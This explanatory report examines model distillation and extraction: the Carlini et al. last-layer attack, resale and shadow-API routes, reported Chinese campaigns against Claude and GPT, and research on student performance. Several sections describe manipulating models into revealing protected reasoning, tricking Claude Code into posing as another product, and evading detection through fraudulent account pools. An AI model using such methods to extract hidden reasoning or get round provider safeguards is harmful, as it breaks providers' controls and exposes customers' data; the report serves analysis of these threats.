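"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" found that the hidden dimension was 1,024 for OpenAI's ada model and 2,048 for babbage. Recovering the whole final layer cost about $4 for ada and $12 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the researchers recovered only the hidden dimension, for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that these dimensions were correct but asked the researchers not to publish them. They estimated that the full layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000 but did not extract them. OpenAI had approved the work beforehand, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

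OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Among other measures, the paper suggests stopping customers from adjusting tokens and viewing probabilities in the same request, since the attack is ten times cheaper with both. OpenAI had already withdrawn a related option in 2023, which returned probabilities for text that the customer supplied. Han and colleagues' method would need something similar from a closed teacher. According to Libon and colleagues, many providers have since restricted access to token probabilities because of the risk of extraction.

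The result was still far from a copy of the model. LLaMA 65B's last layer, for example, has 32,000 by 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the model's 65 billion. The last layer can't produce a sentence without the layers that compute the internal state. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to those layers, because the operations between them are not linear. They also saw no immediate practical use for the recovered layer. A distiller who wants the teacher's abilities still has to train a student.

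### Routes to a teacher's replies

The NSA, CISA and FBI allege that Chinese companies reach American models through the providers' own APIs, cloud platforms, aggregators that forward requests to many providers, resellers, and premium subscriptions that teams of developers share. Anthropic also describes logs of other people's exchanges as a source. The agencies' public account gives few figures on individual routes, so several entries in this table are inferences from how each route works.

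| Route | Volume | Price | Quality of the data | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account with the provider | Up to the account's quota | Official price per token | The advertised model, with every feature on sale | High: the provider knows the customer |
| Shared subscriptions | Small per account, large in bulk | Flat fee, so cheap per reply under heavy use | The advertised model, with fewer settings | Medium: usage may look unlike one person's |
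| Cloud platform | Large | Depends on the cloud contract | The advertised model, with most features | Medium: the cloud company knows the customer |
| Aggregator | Large | Varies | Usually the advertised model | Low for the provider, which may see only the aggregator |
| Reseller | Large while its accounts last | Often a fraction of the official price | Uncertain | Low: hidden operators and pooled accounts |
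| Bought logs | Whatever others have asked | Depends on the seller | Prompts the buyer did not choose, from a model it cannot check | Very low: the buyer sends the provider nothing |

Shared subscriptions show the trade-off between price and traceability most clearly. A subscription costs the same however much the customer uses it, and the agencies say that buying in bulk saves the companies money. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that they single out StepFun for using pools of employee accounts. But a subscription that runs day and night at the volume of a whole company doesn't look like one person's use, and Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* lists both patterns among the advisory's warning signs.

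When a customer uses a model through a cloud company or aggregator, that intermediary knows who the customer is, but the model's developer may see only requests from the intermediary. The agencies also say that some aggregators automatically obscure data about their users. The agencies therefore want developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare records, although SecureWorld points out that competing laboratories have no established way of doing so.

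An intermediary may be legitimate. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, distinguish documented channels from what they call shadow APIs. A documented channel is run by a registered company and discloses where it sends requests. A shadow API sells access on its own credentials, doesn't disclose its route to the model, and serves regions that the provider has closed. They found 17 shadow APIs in the code behind 187 academic papers. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17, and four services had closed by the time of writing.

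Bought logs fit badly into the (Q, D, P) framework because a buyer has a query budget of zero and still ends up with thousands of replies. The size of this supply may be impossible to measure from outside. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *What the Middleman Delivers* that a reseller can store every conversation while returning correct answers, and that comparing its answers with the official ones would not reveal the storage.

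Apart from logs, all these routes depend on access that a provider may cut off. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time because providers are getting better at detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But a distiller keeps the replies it has already collected, so losing access would harm its next model more than the one it has finished.

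### Whether resold access delivers the advertised model

A reseller can charge for an expensive model and pass the request to a cheap one, so a distiller could train on a weaker teacher without knowing it.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three shadow APIs, using questions whose answers help identify the underlying model. Eleven of the 24 combinations of model and service failed the test. At two of the services, responses sold as GPT-5 looked more like those of GLM-4, a small open-weight model. Two services appeared to answer requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model with its ordinary chat model. When the researchers ran the identification method on models they controlled, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest services, so such errors are unlikely to explain eleven failures.

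The problem may be less common elsewhere. BazaarLink's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) reports signs of substitution at 10 of 171 endpoints over two weeks in April, and persistent signs at only two. BazaarLink is a vendor with an interest in the market and used its own criteria. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues chose three popular services and do not claim that the other 14 behave the same way.

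Wu and colleagues tested newer models at 20 resellers. They asked questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 can answer but cheaper models tend to miss, and compared the answers with those from the official APIs. Seven of the ten low-price resellers gave significantly different results for at least one model, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. At one cheap reseller, the model sold as Claude Opus 5 answered correctly 70% of the time, compared with 99% through Anthropic's API. The difference between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07), and wrong answers don't prove that a reseller substituted another model, because it may have changed the instructions or settings instead.

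A relay can also pass this test while using a different model for some of its answers. When Wu and colleagues simulated a relay that answered a quarter of its Astra requests with GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, the test flagged it only 4% of the time. They sent all their requests from the United States and chose services with English interfaces and card payment, so their results may not apply to the "transfer stations" that serve Chinese laboratories.

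The low price can be misleading too. Five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could confirm from the account balance that one of these relays charged for the excess. Even without extra tokens, a relay that charges 40% of the official price but answers half the requests with a weaker model effectively charges 80% of the official price for each reply from the genuine model.

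Distillers who can check replies are better protected. The start-up would notice if fewer repairs passed its tests, and it would discard the failures anyway. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies check the quality of the replies they receive to detect providers' countermeasures. The same checks would probably catch a careless reseller. A hobbyist who collects essays or general conversation has no such test.

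### Models released only to selected users

Some providers release a model only to organisations they have chosen, which cuts Q more than anything else. Nobody can open an account under a false name, so resellers and aggregators can resell access only if a selected user gives it to them. The provider also has fewer customers to watch, and knows who they are.

D stays the same, because the distiller's prompts are its own. It can keep them ready and send them when the model, or a similar one, goes on general sale. A restricted release therefore delays distillation for as long as the restriction lasts. The NSA, CISA and FBI's list of Moonshot's teachers fits this account. It includes Claude Fable 5, which CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes as Anthropic's most advanced commercially available model. It doesn't include any model that was open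 only to selected users. This is weak evidence, because the agencies may not know of every teacher.

A selected user could still train on the replies, and an intruder could steal them from that user's systems. The last column of the next table accounts for both possibilities. All the entries are judgements about what each distiller could plausibly reach, given its resources and the routes open to it.

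| Distiller | Query budget (Q) | Data budget (D) | Interface profile (P) | Models open only to selected users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory barred from the service | Millions, while its accounts last | Very large: staff, its own models and bought logs supply prompts | Text, summaries, tool calls and grades, as far as the route passes them on | Little, unless a selected user leaks or resells access |
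| Rival with lawful access | Up to its contract's limits, under its own name | Very large | Every feature on sale | Unlikely: the provider can leave out a competitor |
| Small firm or academic | Thousands to tens of thousands | Similar, on one subject | Every feature on sale | Possible for an approved partner, under close watch |
| Hobbyist | Hundreds to thousands; none with a public dataset | Whatever is free to download | Text, and any traces that others have published | None |
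| Malicious user | Thousands, until the provider closes the account | Small, on one subject | Text, with refusals on the subject it wants | Only through a stolen account |
| State | Millions, through companies or proxies | Very large, including specialist material | The same as the companies or proxies it uses | Some, if its spies get into a selected user's systems |
| Insider at the provider | Few or none: it can copy stored replies | Whatever the provider has kept | Possibly full traces and token probabilities | Possibly, even before release |

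## What do the reported campaigns show?

Public accusations began soon after DeepSeek's app became the most popular free iPhone app in early 2025. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that OpenAI said it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distilling its models, and that OpenAI investigated DeepSeek among others. This was a suspicion, and there was no public count of exchanges (requests to a model and its replies). Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (12 February 2026) describes a memo to US lawmakers in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on its work and that of other American laboratories.

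Google also reported a case in early 2026. According to Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, it involved 100,000 queries to Gemini, Google's family of models. That is a large number for one customer, but less than 1% of the total Anthropic published the same winter.

### Anthropic's February figures

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

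| Company | Exchanges | What it wanted | Basis of attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, data analysis, computer use, image recognition | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
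| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product roadmap |

MiniMax accounts for about four-fifths of the total, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1%. Anthropic gave no start or end dates for these campaigns, so nobody can calculate a daily rate.

The number of accounts is a poor guide to the size of a campaign. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. A distiller who buys access from such a network may use a few of its accounts or thousands.

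DeepSeek's campaign was the smallest, but its purpose is unusually easy to infer from its prompts. Some were requests for "censorship-safe" ways to answer questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic infers that DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. An ordinary customer would have little use for thousands of such answers. The accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated bursts, which suggests an organised project rather than a few curious employees.

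The White House made a similar accusation on 23 April, in a memo quoted by Lawfare. It says foreign entities, mainly in China, are using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to distil American models. Axios reports that Michael Kratsios said such campaigns let foreign developers release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The number of accounts is similar to Anthropic's figure, and the memo may repeat what the companies had told the government.

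### Anthropic's September figures

Anthropic's September report covers seven companies and gives much larger numbers. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to specific laboratories "with high confidence" and gives totals for five of them. The daily averages below are each total divided by the length of the period, counting May to July as 92 days.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Fraudulent accounts |
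|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million | Nearly 5,000 in the first of two pools |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 | 273 in one ten-day operation |
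| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 | More than 1,500 |

Moonshot sent more requests in total, but DeepSeek sent more than three times as many per day, at least during the two weeks for which Anthropic counted its requests. Those weeks may have been unusually busy.

Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic has measured. Its operators wanted the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 on programming and other long tasks. Every request they sent included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered. They saved the text and converted it into training data. Anthropic says Alibaba used the results to improve versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

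At its peak the campaign produced nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about 850 a day per account, or one every 100 seconds around the clock, which suggests the accounts were automated. Ten days at the peak rate would add almost 30 million exchanges, so Alibaba's total depends heavily on when the count stops. A much smaller figure from earlier in the summer could therefore be consistent with the September total.

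The February and September figures are harder to compare. DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times its entire February total. DeepSeek may have used Claude far more, but Anthropic may also have become better at recognising DeepSeek's traffic. The content had also changed, because DeepSeek was by then allegedly forwarding its own customers' requests to Claude.

Anthropic gives no totals for SenseTime, which bought logs of other people's exchanges, or for MiniMax, which allegedly ran its own proxy service. Both could have gathered a lot of training data that isn't included in the table.

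### Customers' requests sent to Claude

According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period and presented the replies as the work of its own Kimi model. Anthropic says Moonshot also saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training.

DeepSeek was more selective. Its software checked incoming requests for signs that the customer was using a coding tool such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and sent some of those requests to Claude Opus. Some of the forwarded requests came from an IT operator working with data from a Russian government agency linked to the defence ministry, and exposed working login details for a government database. Others came from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese city's police.

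According to Anthropic, Xiaomi answered its customers with its own MiMo models, saved the sessions and later replayed them through Claude to produce better training examples. Most of this traffic to Claude began just as a free trial of MiMo-V2-Pro was ending. Anthropic suggests Xiaomi may have offered the trial partly to attract programmers whose sessions it could reuse. But companies often offer free trials to win customers, so the timing is weak evidence of that motive.

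These requests are especially useful to a distiller because the prompts come from people with real work to do and the company doesn't have to write them. But relaying also gives customers better answers, so a company might do it just to make its product look good. Moonshot relayed about 30,000 requests a day, while all the traffic that Anthropic attributed to the company averaged about 250,000 a day. If those ten days were typical, relaying was a small part of Moonshot's activity.

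A middleman could have caused some of this without Moonshot's or DeepSeek's knowledge, but probably not all of it. Many of the relayed requests did come through third-party routing services. However, a reseller who substitutes models to save money would pick a cheaper one than Claude Opus. Anthropic also says that both companies had built systems to extract Claude's reasoning for training, which a dishonest reseller would not need.

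### The agencies' advisory

The advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published on 8 September gives fewer figures than Anthropic's report but covers more American models. The agencies allege that six Chinese companies have extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, they list the teacher models and the skills each company wanted, but not the number of accounts or exchanges.

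The advisory's "millions" is cautious compared with Anthropic's figures, which add up to about 190 million exchanges for five companies within a few months. Both can be true, but the advisory doesn't independently confirm the larger number.

The agencies allege that StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models between late 2025 and early 2026 to improve the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4 model. StepFun is the only company on their list that is absent from Anthropic's reports. The agencies also say that Alibaba wanted help with customer service dialogue and creating images and characters, and that MiniMax used Claude, Gemini and Claude Code to improve its M2 model.

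Some of the listed activity isn't distillation. MiniMax used Claude Code to write and analyse its own software, and tried to trick it into acting as a MiniMax product. This may break Anthropic's rules, but it doesn't show that MiniMax trained M2 on the output.

The agencies go further and call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' model development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That isn't enough to support the claim. Showing that distillation is the core of a model's training requires comparing it with everything else that went into the model, and the number of requests to Claude measures only the distillation.

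### OpenAI's September report

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes the company's investigation of an effort to extract the protected reasoning that its models produce before they answer. The operators manipulated the models into reproducing this reasoning, which customers are not supposed to see. They did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into stored conversations.

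Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* gives the sequence. The activity began on 1 July at a low level and peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted one extraction pattern. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July. It later found similar prompts from more than 15,000 users, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*

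OpenAI's attribution is more tentative than Anthropic's. OpenAI believes that people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of the effort, but it isn't sure whether all the operators belonged to one group. It didn't say how many of the 15,000 users who tried something similar had links to Moonshot, so they can't all be counted as Moonshot accounts. It also didn't say how often the attempts succeeded.

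The technique does not show who is using it either. Tom's Hardware reports that independent security researchers tested a related method on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models in early July, then disclosed it to the companies. Academics and distillers were trying similar methods that month.

The campaign also looks small beside the others. At its peak, users averaged about four requests each over two days, while Alibaba's accounts averaged about 850 each per day. This pattern is consistent with testing a method or spreading requests thinly to avoid notice. A reply that reveals hidden reasoning is also more useful to a distiller than an ordinary one, so the number of requests alone may understate the campaign's importance.

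### What a provider's logs can prove

The provider has a record of what each account sent and received, so it is a good source on the volume and subject of the requests. The provider has more difficulty establishing which company was behind an account and whether that company trained a model on the replies.

In February, Anthropic attributed the campaigns using network addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Metadata that identify a particular researcher are strong evidence, but shared infrastructure is weaker because resellers use it for many customers. The accounts tied to Alibaba also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, and Anthropic does not explain how it decided which exchanges to count as Alibaba's.

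The number of exchanges a provider counts can be much larger than the number used as training data. Suppose, as an invented example, that a provider links a pool of accounts to one laboratory and counts a million exchanges. Of these, 300,000 come from other customers of the same reseller. The laboratory's engineers use 200,000 to get help with their own code, and the laboratory uses another 300,000 to grade or clean data it already has. That leaves 200,000 new answers. If the laboratory discards half of them as wrong or repetitive, it trains its model on 100,000, a tenth of the exchanges counted.

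The provider can estimate most of these categories by reading the prompts, but it can't see what the laboratory throws away. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June, but says that Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected.

The count can also be too low because it leaves out accounts the provider never detected, logs bought from other people, and requests to other providers' models.

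A provider can sometimes see much of what a distiller does with the data, because the distiller also uses the teacher model to help engineer the training. According to Anthropic, SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and Zhipu used Claude to improve its training process. Anthropic also claims that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to improve particular Qwen models. That claim may rest on similar evidence, since Alibaba also used Claude to build its internal systems, but Anthropic does not say so.

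Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and could follow the campaign from data collection to launch. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during that period, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it. The switch could be explained by a search for the best available training data or for the best available coding assistant. The type of prompt is therefore better evidence of distillation than the switch.

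Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic has published descriptions and sample prompts but not the logs it used to identify the companies. It has good reasons to withhold the logs, which contain customers' data and would help distillers avoid detection. Anthropic also has an interest in how governments respond, since it supports US export controls on advanced chips and argued in February that the campaigns strengthened the case for them. Its figures may still be right, but this interest makes independent evidence more valuable.

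The claims about Moonshot have the best independent support. OpenAI and Anthropic examined traffic on separate services, and both linked Moonshot to attempts to recover hidden reasoning in the summer of 2026. Both describe people replaying protected reasoning in a new conversation to make a model write it out. The companies share information about such campaigns, so one may have influenced the other's conclusions, but each had its own records to check.

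### Dates that don't fit

Release dates are one of the few parts of the accusations that anyone can check, and they matter because a model can't learn from a teacher that didn't exist when its training ended.

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The models they list include Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok 4 and GPT-5, which all came out after DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Only the older models on the list, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o, could have contributed to those original versions.

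DeepSeek kept releasing updated models under both names, and used the V3 name until December 2025. If the agencies meant the whole series, most of the list is possible. But the period they give still wouldn't fit, because GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, both after any reasonable meaning of "mid-2025".

Other entries are odd because the models they name are so old. The agencies list GPT-3, which dates from 2020, among the models that Moonshot has distilled since at least mid-2025, and "Gemini 1" among those that MiniMax used in late 2025. A laboratory with access to GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro would have little reason to distil either. Perhaps the agencies shortened a longer model name or copied a label from a log.

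DeepSeek and Moonshot may still have distilled American models, but these errors make the lists unreliable evidence of which teacher contributed to which student. The agencies' description of Zhipu is better supported. Help Net Security reports that, according to the agencies, Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to develop step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic separately describes Zhipu collecting reasoning from Opus 4.8 in June.

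### The dispute over Kimi K3

The argument about dates was most heated over Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026. Quartz (2026) describes it as an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot said only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were better overall. The following week, the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American technology to build it, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions.

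Moonshot denied that it had created K3 through distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Several researchers outside the company also doubted the accusation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute and co-founder of the AI company Snorkel, argued that Fable 5 had been publicly available only since 1 July, and that nobody could collect that much data, train a model and release it in two weeks.

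Fable 5 first came out in June, about five weeks before K3, so Moonshot may have had more time than Hancock allowed for. Training and testing a model of K3's size takes much longer than collecting the data, so data collection would not have been the main obstacle. At Alibaba's peak rate, a distiller could gather about 40 million exchanges in two weeks and about 100 million in five.

The strength of the objection depends on what Moonshot is accused of doing. If the claim is that K3 owes most of its ability to Fable 5, five weeks is very short. The agencies later said that Moonshot "extracted significant Claude Fable 5 data to train its Kimi-K3 model". Moonshot could have added such data in a late round of fine-tuning, after building most of the model, and could then truthfully deny that it had created K3 by distillation.

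Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, also had a broader reason for scepticism. SiliconANGLE quotes him as saying that distillation has become less important as Chinese models approach the frontier and developers rely more on reinforcement learning. This is a good reason to doubt that copying answers explains K3's performance. It is a weaker reason to doubt the importance of distillation in general, because a teacher model can also grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning, as Claude allegedly did for DeepSeek.

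Anthropic's September report gives the Fable 5 claim little support. Anthropic says only one of the distillation cases in the report involved Fable, and the one it describes is Zhipu's abandoned attempt to collect the model's cyber skills. In Moonshot's case, it says the great majority of the relayed customer requests went to Opus. The report covers only selected cases, so Anthropic may have given the agencies unpublished evidence. Moonshot could also have bought logs of other people's exchanges with Fable. But the public evidence that Moonshot used Claude is much better than the public evidence that it trained K3 on Fable 5.

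OpenAI's investigation also doesn't establish whether Moonshot used OpenAI's models to help develop K3, as Business Today suggests it may have. The campaign OpenAI describes peaked more than a week after K3's release, so requests from that peak can't have helped train the released version. Only the low-level activity in early July came early enough, and Moonshot would have had to use the results almost immediately. The later requests might matter more for Moonshot's next model.

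OpenAI was initially cautious about K3, and its president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation* also reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called Chinese open models "excellent" and urged the government to let American companies use them. Huang could be right about that policy even if Moonshot did distil Claude.

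The researchers quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) complained that the accusation lacked evidence, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations. The complaint was fair in July, when the White House had made a specific charge without publishing supporting data. The agencies partly addressed it in their advisory by naming Fable 5 as a teacher, but their passage on Moonshot leaves out when the company collected the data and how much.

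A lab can also use both technical innovation and distillation, so evidence of one isn't evidence against the other. Moonshot could have designed a better architecture and still trained the model partly on Claude's replies.

### Beijing's replies

China's commerce ministry responded to the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power. The ministry mainly argued that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation.

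The advisory calls distillation "a legitimate and useful technique in AI research", but the agencies object to companies using false identities and proxies to get around a provider's restrictions. The ministry's general denial covers this charge, but its point about common practice does not address it.

The ministry has a stronger case when it says the allegations lack a legal basis, because breaking a provider's terms of use is not the same as stealing intellectual property. Bessent allowed for this difference when he threatened sanctions in a post on 23 July. He said they would be possible when companies carry out covert campaigns "that cross the line into IP theft", but did not say what would count as theft.

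Chinese officials were apparently more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They made no firm commitments. This account comes from a US official, and the Chinese side might describe the meeting differently.

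### What Chinese developers have published

In a November 2026 review carried by The Straits Times, Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Unlike the providers' logs, the academic papers contain descriptions of the training data by the people who trained the models.

*China copiază și la AI. Își antrenează modelele cu cele din SUA* (Moise, 2026) summarises several of the cases. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 responses from OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. They translated the responses with GPT-4o mini, built a bilingual set of 10,750 examples, and used it to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They had the answers assessed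 and improved before training smaller Qwen models on them.

In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the Chinese company Meituan described a more specialised use, in which GPT-4o wrote plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems.

The Alibaba paper, written by the company's own researchers, matters most here. It shows that Alibaba had trained some Qwen models on an American developer's outputs a year before the campaign that Anthropic reported. It doesn't show that Alibaba did the same with Qwen 3.5, 3.6 or 3.7, or that it used false accounts.

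The review also found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper and easier for Chinese manufacturers to use. Such a policy would cover a factory supplier shrinking an open-weight Chinese model to run on its own machines, so it is no evidence that the government ordered or approved the use of fraudulent accounts.

The published projects are far smaller than the alleged campaigns. The Shanghai researchers' 10,750 examples are fewer than Alibaba's accounts allegedly collected in six minutes at their busiest. But the researchers say what they collected, how they processed it and which model they trained. Nobody outside Anthropic and Alibaba can check any of those details for the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

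## How much of the teacher's capability does the student gain?

Researchers measure how much the student learned from a campaign by testing it before and after training and comparing both scores with the teacher's, because the number of exchanges doesn't show this. The invented start-up's base model repaired 150 of 500 bugs and its teacher repaired 350, so a student that repairs 250 has closed half the gap. The same student might close none of the gap on history questions, so the result applies only to the test used.

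### Students that copied ChatGPT's style

The best-known negative result comes from Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two LLaMA models, of 7 and 13 billion parameters, on ChatGPT's answers. They gathered about 87,000 examples already online for broad training, mostly conversations users had shared. They also had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, for narrow training.

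The broadly trained students did no better than their base models on tests of coding, factual recall and exam questions, and sometimes did worse. Yet crowd workers who compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, rated about 70% of them as equal or better.

On Natural Questions, a test of factual recall, the larger LLaMA model scored 20 before any training, 15 after the broad training and 27 after the narrow training. ChatGPT scored 31. Training on the 6,000 narrow examples closed about 64% of the gap with ChatGPT, while training on the much larger broad set widened it.

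The broadly trained students mostly learned how ChatGPT writes. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, LLaMA also wrote a list 13% of the time before this training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. The students also picked up ChatGPT's confident tone, which made their factual errors harder for the crowd workers to notice.

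Part of the difference on Natural Questions may come from answer format. The test is scored by exact match, so it favours answers of a few words, which the narrow training taught and the conversational training discouraged. That would exaggerate both the loss and the gain, but it doesn't explain why the broad students also failed to improve at coding.

### The students of DeepSeek-R1

In early 2025 DeepSeek got much better results from the same basic method. It first trained a teacher, R1, largely by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report, describes an early version called R1-Zero that learned only in this way. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The finished R1 scored 79.8%.

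DeepSeek then used about 800,000 examples to fine-tune open-weight Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. About 600,000 of these contained reasoning, and the rest covered writing and other general tasks, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) reports that the students with 32 and 70 billion parameters outperformed o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, in mathematics and coding.

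DeepSeek also compared distillation with training a 32-billion-parameter model directly, using the same kind of reinforcement learning that had produced R1. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that the distilled models did better than the small models DeepSeek trained directly. A small model apparently learns more from a strong model's worked solutions than from trial and error with the same effort. The comparison is DeepSeek's own, and a longer or better-tuned reinforcement learning run might have narrowed the difference.

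DeepSeek also owned the teacher, so it had R1's full reasoning and could choose which solutions to keep. Someone distilling a closed model usually gets a summary of the reasoning at best, so for them these results are closer to an upper limit than to a typical outcome.

### Why the results of 2023 and 2025 differ

The 2025 students learned from reasoning traces, while the 2023 students mostly learned from finished answers. A finished answer to a mathematics problem contains the result but may leave out the checks and false starts that led to it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's experiment with rebuilt traces is good evidence that the traces matter, because it used the same student and questions with and without them.

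The 2025 students also started from **stronger base models**. Gudibande and colleagues argued that fine-tuning mainly draws out capabilities the base model already has. In their experiments, moving to a larger base model improved the scores far more than adding ChatGPT data did. DeepSeek's report supports this view, because R1-Zero improved so much without any worked solutions that most of the necessary knowledge must already have been in its base model. DeepSeek attributes that knowledge partly to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining data.

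Factual recall hardly changed between R1-Zero and the finished R1, two versions of the teacher. R1-Zero answered 30.3% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and R1 answered 30.1%. The model's rating in programming contests, however, rose from 1,444 to 2,029. These results reflect post-training of the teacher, not distillation, but they fit the finding that later training improves a model's methods more easily than its store of facts.

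The last difference is that answers in mathematics and programming can be checked. DeepSeek could discard wrong solutions before training on them, and a benchmark could measure the improvement exactly. It would be harder to filter 87,000 general conversations.

The amount of data also changed. Even if R1's 800,000 examples averaged only 1,000 tokens each, they would contain 800 million tokens, more than five times as many as the largest dataset of 2023. No experiment varied all these factors one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The two results also partly agree, because R1's students improved most in a few well-defined subjects and the 2023 student models did best on a narrow subject.

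### What limits a student

More data eventually stops helping. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out a formula for this from a large set of training runs at Apple. Their teachers and students ranged from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and they trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model by its loss on ordinary English text, where a lower loss means better predictions. In slightly shortened form, their law is

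$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

Here L_S is the student's loss and L_T is the teacher's. N_S is the number of parameters in the student and D_S is the number of tokens it learns from. A, B, α, β and γ are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results. The factor g depends on how much better the teacher is than the student could have become on its own, and grows as the teacher improves.

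In an invented case, the teacher's loss is 2.0, g and γ are 1, and the two fractions are 0.3 each, so the student's loss is 2.6. If β is 0.5, sixteen times as much data cuts the second fraction to 0.075 and the loss to 2.375. No amount of data can bring the loss below 2.3, because the remaining 0.3 comes from the student's size. A hobbyist with a small model reaches such a limit long before a laboratory with a large one.

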